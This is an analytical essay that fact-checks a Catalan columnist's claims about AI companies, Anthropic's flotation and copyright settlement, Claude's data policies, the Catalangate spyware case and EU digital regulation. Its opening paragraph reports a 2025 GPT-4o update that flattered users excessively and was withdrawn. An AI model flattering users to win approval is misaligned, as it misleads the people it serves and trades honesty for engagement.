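Still, the goals can converge. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users excessively, and partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A chatbot company that depends on advertising would have the same reason as TikTok to keep people using its product. "Exactly the same operation" is wrong as a description of today's models, but it's a reasonable warning about what they could become under a bad business model.

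### Who supplied the chips?

In *Aquí s'hi juga* ("There's gambling here"), Ganyet (2026) compares Anthropic's first sale of shares to the public, on 19 November, to a scene in *Casablanca*. Captain Renault closes Rick's café, saying he is shocked to find gambling there, and a croupier then hands him his winnings. Ganyet says that Anthropic raised about $81.3 billion and that its founders are now worth some $18 billion each, but that the rest of us supplied the gambling chips: books, the web and our conversations.

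His total is right. Qué!'s *Anthropic fija en 83 dólares su salida a bolsa* (2026) gives $81.34 billion at $83 a share, the largest flotation ever. Nearly $2 billion of that went to existing shareholders, who were selling about 23.65 million of the shares, according to iProUP's *Anthropic apunta a una de las mayores salidas a bolsa* (2026). That left the company with the $79.4 billion that Perfil's *Se conoció cuánto dinero recaudará Anthropic con su promocionada salida* (2026) reports, before any extra shares the banks might sell.

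Ganyet writes that the shares opened at $111.50 and were below $83 by the following Tuesday, down 29% from their peak in four sessions, although nothing about the company had changed. So the founders' fortunes are less solid than they look. Ganyet doesn't mention that the founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, though they will still choose where it goes.

Ganyet says that Anthropic downloaded more than 482,000 books from pirate libraries to train Claude, and that its settlement with authors cost $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book and less than 2% of what the company has just raised. His per-book figure is correct ($1.5 billion over 482,460 works is $3,109, before lawyers' fees), but he greatly understates the downloads, which exceeded seven million pirated copies. The 482,460 works are those that qualified for the settlement after the lawyers had removed duplicates and books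 without the necessary US copyright registration.

He also runs together two things that the court separated. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, which US law permits without the author's consent, and so was scanning print books that Anthropic had bought. Keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. So the $1.5 billion pays for the piracy and not for the training. If Anthropic had bought one copy of each book, it would have owed the authors nothing more under that ruling. This is worse for writers than Ganyet's version, and it would have given him a stronger argument about who supplies and who profits. (The law isn't settled. Two days later another judge in the same court, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta in a similar case but wrote that training on copyrighted books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.)

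I think the 2% comparison is a bit unfair, since it compares a cost from 2025 with money from late 2026. When Anthropic agreed to settle, it had just raised $13 billion and had revenue of about $5 billion a year, so it was giving up more than a tenth of that funding round. The settlement was still a good deal for Anthropic, because the law allows up to $150,000 a work for wilful infringement, which would have come to $72 billion.

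### Do chats train Claude?

Ganyet tells his readers that if they use Claude and haven't looked for the setting, which is on by default, Anthropic trains the model on what they write and keeps it for five years. This is mostly right for ordinary users. In August 2025 Anthropic changed its consumer terms and asked people on free and personal paid plans whether to allow training on their data, with permission already switched on. It keeps the data for up to five years if they agree and about 30 days if they refuse. The change didn't cover business accounts or companies that build on Claude through its programming interface, so Ganyet's claim may not apply to readers who use Claude at work.

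In September 2026, during a dispute with researchers in Copenhagen who had shared unpublished work with Claude, Anthropic said that Claude was not trained on user transcripts, *The New York Times* reported. That is hard to reconcile with the company's terms, in which it asks users for permission to train on their transcripts. Perhaps Anthropic meant particular models or accounts, or has not used the permission it collects. Users can't check either way, and the preselected switch is the same weak form of consent that Ganyet complained about with Google and Facebook.

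### Nvidia and the week of outages

In the same column and in *Espia? Quina espia?*, Ganyet discusses what happens when a great deal depends on one company. Nvidia's founder, Jensen Huang, resigned as chief executive in November 2026. The company's shares sank and dragged down the Nasdaq, a technology-heavy American stock index. The board said it would not take him back, and President Trump said on CNBC that he had joined a board meeting to ask for Huang's return.

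Ganyet says nearly all AI runs on Nvidia's chips. That's an exaggeration, because Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips, and Anthropic uses Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's. But most other companies don't have such an alternative.

The outages are weaker evidence. Within a week that November, Microsoft's services failed, a fault stopped flights across the United States, and JPMorgan Chase's customers lost online banking and payments for hours in an outage that also affected other banks. Markwayne Mullin, the US secretary of homeland security, passed on a suggestion from an unnamed industry contact that superintelligence might be responsible. Ganyet prefers more ordinary explanations: a flood of data that destabilised old air traffic equipment, a months-old Microsoft bug combined with more traffic and fewer servers, and an update the bank had made that morning. He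 adds that these explanations are compatible with extra traffic caused by AI. Microsoft ruled out AI agents as a cause of its own failure.

Microsoft's outage does show the danger of having so many offices rely on one supplier. The flights don't show this, because a government agency runs American air traffic control, which would be a single system no matter who owned the AI companies. None of the three failures shows that anyone has too much power over AI specifically.

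### How few is too few?

Ganyet's most useful example is the failure of Character.AI, which offers chatbots in the form of characters. Ganyet (2026) describes it in *Comprar les persones, deixar el cadàver* ("Buy the people, leave the corpse"). In August 2024 Google spent about $2.7 billion to license the company's technology and rehire its two founders, without buying the company. Character.AI kept its users, lawsuits and computing bills, and filed for insolvency on 12 October 2026. Evidently a big firm can take what it wants from a small rival without a formal takeover, the kind of deal competition authorities find easiest to stop. But by the time of the filing, one of the founders, Noam Shazeer, had left Google for OpenAI, so Google's money didn't keep him away from its competitors for long.

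Ganyet concludes from the insolvency papers that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's assistant are in the same position, using lots of computing, earning little revenue and staking everything on the future. His figures don't support that. He says Character.AI was losing eight or nine million dollars a month, which seems to come from subtracting its best month's revenue, $5.3 million in August 2026, from a computing bill of $13.8 million a month in late 2024. The company had since moved to cheaper chips, cut staff and replaced its own models with other people's open ones. "Little revenue" is also wrong for Anthropic, whose revenue was in the billions by 2025, and for Meta, which can pay for its assistant out of advertising, though both may still lose enormous sums on AI.

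The leading AI models come from companies that compete hard, which counts against the claim that AI is in too few hands. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep overtaking one another. They poach each other's staff, and Musk's xAI sued OpenAI over trade secrets, a case that a federal judge dismissed in June 2026, according to Forbes México's *OpenAI consigue que se desestime demanda por violación de secretos comerciales* (2026). The best Chinese open-weight models are only some months behind. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day. Nobody has a monopoly on models, but chips, data centres and capital are much more concentrated. As Character.AI shows, a company that uses a free model still has to pay for the machines to run it.

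Ganyet objects to both the arms race and the concentration of power, but in these columns he hasn't dealt with a possible conflict between the remedies. The usual remedy for concentration is more competitors, which could make the race faster. The complaints themselves are compatible, since a handful of companies can race fiercely. Rules that bind all the companies at once would avoid the conflict better than breaking up the leaders would.

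Counting companies also misses the power of individuals inside them, which worried OpenAI's own founders. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that the structure under discussion could leave Musk with "unilateral absolute control" over a human-level AI. Musk left the board the following year and later sued, accusing OpenAI of betraying its founding mission. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026), which reported that he had sought $150 billion. Bolsamania's *Musk pierde el juicio contra Sam Altman (OpenAI)* (2026) put the figure at $134 billion. Musk now runs another AI company, and Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta. Five competing companies are enough for a lively market, but if a single person controls each one, only five people make the decisions.

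## What he says it means for citizens in Catalonia and Spain

Ganyet's main warning to ordinary citizens is that whatever companies know about them can end up with the state. He has a personal reason to worry, because his phone is one of those in the Catalangate case.

### What Citizen Lab found

Citizen Lab's *CatalanGate* (2022) reports that at least 65 people were targeted with spyware, mostly between 2017 and 2020. They included legislators, lawyers, activists, some of their relatives and every Catalan president since 2010, though Carles Puigdemont was targeted through his wife, staff and associates. Sixty-three people were targeted with Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, and four with Candiru, a rival product, including two who were targeted with both.

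Pegasus gives its operator access to the phone's messages, files, location, microphone and camera. Encryption doesn't protect the messages, because the spyware reads them on the phone itself. Attackers installed it either by texting a link that infected the phone if the owner tapped it, or by exploiting flaws in apps such as WhatsApp and Apple's iMessage, which required no mistake by the owner.

The researchers examined the phones of people who had agreed to take part, and concluded with high confidence that the spyware had infected the phones of 51 of the 63 Pegasus targets. They couldn't confirm an infection for the other 12. The true total is probably higher, because their tools worked much better on iPhones and about 80% of phones in Spain ran Android.

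NSO says it sells Pegasus only to governments. Citizen Lab found strong circumstantial evidence pointing to Spain, but didn't conclusively identify the government responsible. The targets and the timing were of obvious interest to the Spanish government, and its intelligence service, the CNI, was reportedly an NSO customer. One text message contained part of the recipient's tax number. A foreign government would have taken a large diplomatic risk by running such an operation inside Spain for years, often while posing as Spanish authorities.

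The political scientist Olivas Osuna (2023) objects in *The Pegasus spyware scandal* that nobody independently validated the report, and that Citizen Lab entrusted fieldwork to an activist with no previous experience. These objections have some merit. Elies Campo, one of the targets, helped organise the search for other victims and is listed as an author of the report, and Citizen Lab later corrected a case in which it had confused two people's results. Amnesty International checked four of the Pegasus cases and agreed with Citizen Lab's findings in all four, but that is a small sample. The Spanish government's later admissions are more convincing, because it had good reason not to make them.

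### Ganyet's own phone

Ganyet told Catalonia Today that, as far as he knew, there had been attempts to get into his phone, but he didn't know whether they had succeeded. He said Citizen Lab's analysis had confirmed his suspicions.

The evidence is stronger than he suggests. Citizen Lab lists one Pegasus text message sent to him and three confirmed infections of his phone, on or around 23 October 2019, 8 January 2020 and 2 March 2020. It counts an infection as confirmed only if the spyware got onto the phone, so the attempts did succeed. Perhaps he meant that he doesn't know what the attackers took. Citizen Lab doesn't say what they took either.

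Ganyet's phone was first infected nine days after the Supreme Court set off large protests by sentencing independence leaders to prison. Citizen Lab dates infections of six other people's phones to the following six days. But Ganyet isn't a politician, and the report doesn't explain why anyone would want to spy on him.

### The government's answer

Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez admitted in 2022 that the CNI had hacked the phones of 18 Catalan separatist leaders, but said the courts had authorised it, according to Malay Mail (2023). His government dismissed the CNI's director, Paz Esteban, in May 2022. It also announced that someone had used Pegasus on Sánchez's own phone.

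The state has a better case than Ganyet allows. The 2017 independence referendum went ahead although the Constitutional Court had found it illegal, and the Catalan parliament then voted to secede. An intelligence service would naturally take an interest in that. Spanish law requires the CNI to get a Supreme Court judge's permission before it intercepts communications. The CNI said it had spied on Pere Aragonès, who later became president of Catalonia, because he was secretly coordinating the Committees for the Defence of the Republic, activist groups known for blocking roads.

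But this covers only some of the people on the list. ANC and UNPO's *Pegasus Submission* (2026), a complaint to United Nations experts, says that Spain has never explained what happened to the other 47. The ANC, a pro-independence organisation, is a party to the dispute, since several of its leaders were targets. The submission also argues that the court orders for two former ANC presidents don't mention spyware. If so, a judge who thought he was approving a phone tap may have given the CNI control of a microphone, a camera and years of stored messages.

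The figure of 18 also looks too low. In July 2026 the government told a judge that the CNI had also got into the phone of David Fernàndez, a journalist and former member of the Catalan parliament (Solé Altimira, *El CNI admite cuatro años después que espió al exdiputado*, elDiario.es, 2026). The CNI hadn't disclosed this in 2022. Citizen Lab had been too cautious in his case, listing him only as the recipient of one suspicious message.

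That same month Esteban testified about Sergi Sabrià, a politician from the pro-independence party ERC. She said the Supreme Court had approved one infection of his phone in 2020, but denied that the CNI was responsible for two earlier ones that had no judicial permission, according to Solé Altimira (2026), in *La exdirectora del CNI vuelve a escudarse en el secreto oficial*. Either someone else put Pegasus on his phone, the CNI acted without permission, or the forensic dates are wrong.

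### The courts in 2026

In 2022 a Barcelona judge refused to combine the complaints, so several courts are investigating parts of what may be a single operation. In February 2026 a judge in one of these cases named two former heads of the Civil Guard as formal suspects, the first from that police force, according to Ara's *Two Civil Guard officers charged for the first time* (2026). In June the Supreme Court declined to investigate one of them, Félix Vicente Azón, who had become one of its judges.

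Barcelona's provincial court has pushed the investigations along. In June it reopened the case of two ERC politicians who had filed their complaint in 2020, after a judge took two years to process their appeal (Solé Altimira, 2026, *El juez tarda dos años en tramitar el recurso contra el cierre*). In October it backed the decision to treat Esteban as a suspect in the Aragonès case, which is now nearing the end of the investigation stage (Solé Altimira, 2026, *La Audiencia de Barcelona respalda la "pertinente" imputación de la exdirectora*).

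Other cases have stalled. In March a judge closed the complaint of Josep Costa, a lawyer and former vice-president of the Catalan parliament, because Costa hadn't handed over his phone and the judge didn't accept Citizen Lab's report as proof. Amnesty accuses prosecutors of obstructing the investigations, according to *Amnistía Internacional acusa a la Fiscalía de "obstaculizar" las causas* (Solé Altimira, 2026). *El Gobierno limita las investigaciones sobre el espionaje del CNI* (Solé Altimira, 2026) reports that the government has refused to give judges details of the spying that the Supreme Court approved, saying the details could compromise national defence.

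Ganyet named Spain alongside China as a state that attacks dissent, but in Spain, unlike in China, judges investigate the country's former spy chief at the request of the people she is suspected of spying on. Still, a judge can't decide whether the CNI stayed within its permission if the government won't disclose the terms of that permission. What has happened since 2022 is the strongest basis for Ganyet's distrust, more so than the original spying.

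### From company records to a police file

Catalangate is an awkward example for the book's claim that security agencies get a permanent record of citizens from companies' data, because Pegasus doesn't need that data. If Google had deleted everything it held on Ganyet in 2018, the attackers could still have got into his phone in 2019. Spyware is partly a substitute for company records. WhatsApp can't read its users' encrypted messages, so an agency that wants them has to break into a phone. Spyware also threatens fewer people than company records do, because attackers choose Pegasus targets one at a time and companies hold records on nearly everybody.

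Some links remain, though. Jordi Baylina, a software developer, received a fake boarding pass for a flight he had bought, which suggests to Citizen Lab that the attackers had seen airline data. The tax number in another message to him more likely came from the state's own files. Once Candiru had infected a computer, it also let its operator use the victim's cloud accounts and reach whatever was stored there.

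The other link is that so many people use the same few apps. A single flaw in WhatsApp exposed 1,400 targets around the world in 2019. But in this case WhatsApp's owner, Meta, which Ganyet attacks, did more for the victims than the Spanish government did. WhatsApp fixed the flaw and warned the targets, which is how the first Catalan cases came to light. Meta sued NSO, and in October 2025 a US judge barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp.

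A different Catalan case fits his argument much better. The Civil Guard wanted to identify an activist who used a pseudonym in Tsunami Democràtic, a protest movement that began in 2019. TechCrunch reported in 2024 that the messaging company Wire had given the police the activist's email address at Proton, an encrypted email provider. Proton then supplied a recovery address at Apple, and Apple supplied a name and two home addresses. The police got this information from metadata that the three companies held for their own reasons, so they didn't need to use spyware or read any messages.

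The phrase "permanent record" still overstates this. The police had to make legal requests to several companies, and most people want them to be able to do that in a murder case. How much a state can learn this way depends on how easily it can get an order and how much data the companies keep. In December 2023, Google announced that it would move people's location history from its servers to their phones, which makes it much harder for police to find out from Google who was near a particular place. A company can therefore reduce the state's power over citizens by storing less data, and a law could require it to do so.

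### Trust in Europe

The headline of Ganyet's interview is "I trust a lot in European values, I trust little in Spain", but he doesn't explain it there. His trust in European values probably reflects the European Union's privacy laws, which are among the strictest in the world and closest to the regulation he wants. Catalangate presumably explains his lack of trust in Spain.

Europe has helped much less against spyware. In 2023 the European Parliament recommended that Spain investigate fully, let the targets see the court orders, cooperate with the courts, reform the law governing the CNI and invite the EU police agency Europol to help. ANC and UNPO say Spain has fallen short on all five. Parliament can't force it to comply, and the EU's treaties leave national security to each member state. The European Court of Human Rights, which isn't an EU body, has also rejected complaints by the former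 Catalan president Quim Torra. Planas (2026) reports the latest of these in *El TEDH desaira al separatismo catalán al rechazar dos recursos*.

So Ganyet can reasonably trust Europe to restrain Google, but he has little reason to expect it to restrain the CNI.

### Blood, good manners and fines

EU law already provides for Ganyet's idea of donating data the way people donate blood. Since 2023, the Data Governance Act has set rules for "data altruism" organisations, which collect data that people volunteer for purposes such as medical research. A Barcelona association, Dades pel Benestar Planetari, was one of the first to register.

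The comparison is limited because blood donors give only their own blood. Someone who donates an address book, a set of messages or a genome also gives away information about friends and relatives who never agreed. Donated blood is also used up, while anyone who holds data can copy it and use it for a new purpose years later. The idea can work if the organisation has a narrow purpose and no way to sell what it collects, which rules out most of the companies he criticises.

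He also wants citizens to use social media responsibly, and his book has a chapter on the power people have there and what happens when they misuse it. This advice is sensible for adults but not much use to the children in his November column about TikTok. Ganyet cites a study of more than 1,000 Spanish users aged twelve to eighteen, in which one in five spent over two hours a day on the app.

Maldita's investigation prompted the column, and Maldita had just published a second part about live broadcasts. Its journalists found 78 broadcasts by minors in thirteen countries, with 1,900 sexually explicit comments. Ganyet describes how a user who watches videos of children, likes them and comments on a broadcast soon gets recommendations for accounts that sell abuse material.

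Ganyet's remedy, putting pressure on TikTok's profits, makes economic sense if the pressure is large enough. In a hypothetical case, a platform saves €300 million a year by employing too few moderators and has a one-in-ten chance each year of being fined. The fine would have to exceed €3 billion before hiring the moderators became cheaper. Regulators can also raise the odds of a fine, which may be easier than raising the amount.

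Ganyet doesn't mention that a platform will remove anything doubtful if it faces enormous fines for what it leaves up and none for what it wrongly takes down. The breast cancer campaigns whose removal he complained about would be among the first things it removed. A good law would therefore have to punish careless removal too.

### What EU law already does

Three EU laws now cover much of what he asks of companies.

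| Law | Main duties | Maximum fine, as a share of worldwide annual revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digital Services Act (DSA) | The largest platforms must assess and reduce the risks they create, including risks to children, offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, and give approved researchers access to data | 6% |
| Digital Markets Act (DMA) | "Gatekeepers" such as Google and Meta may not combine personal data from different services without consent or favour their own products, and must let users take their data elsewhere | 10%, or 20% for repeat offences |
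| AI Act | Nobody may use AI for certain purposes, such as social scoring. Makers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, and makers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce serious risks | 7% for banned uses, 3% for makers of general-purpose models |

The DSA also requires platforms to explain removals and let users appeal, which gives the breast cancer campaigners some protection. And it lets the European Commission hit TikTok's profits in the way Ganyet wants.

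So far the Commission has used these powers slowly and lightly. It took two years to issue its first DSA fine, €120 million against X in December 2025. In February 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the law, two years after opening its investigation. The first DMA fines, in April 2025, were €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta, about half a day's revenue for each company. Meta was fined for making people choose between paying for Facebook and Instagram and letting it combine their data for advertising, a practice close to the one Ganyet criticises in his complaint about consent.

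The laws do less about who owns the infrastructure. The DMA regulates how gatekeepers behave but doesn't normally break them up. The Commission didn't begin investigating whether the DMA should cover Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services until November 2025. None of the three laws would have stopped Catalangate, and the AI Act exempts systems that states use only for national security.

### How flexible should the rules be?

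*Regular la IA, una utopia?* (Ortega, 2026), published by 3CatInfo, reports that Aleix Valls, founder of the company We Artificial, wants regulation flexible enough to adapt as AI changes. Like Ganyet, he says AI has no will of its own. The article appeared eight days after Coxon's resignation, when the Catalan media were full of warnings about AI.

The history of the AI Act supports Valls. The Commission's first draft, from April 2021, had no specific rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared the following year, and legislators had to add them while still negotiating the law. But companies can also use flexibility to put off obligations they dislike. In November 2025, after heavy industry lobbying, the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

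Valls's argument works best for technical details. The AI Act presumes that a model poses serious risks if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can change that number without a new law. The Commission should have that power because the number is only a rough guess at which models are dangerous. There is much less reason for flexibility about who may read a citizen's messages and with whose permission, because that doesn't depend on how good the technology is.
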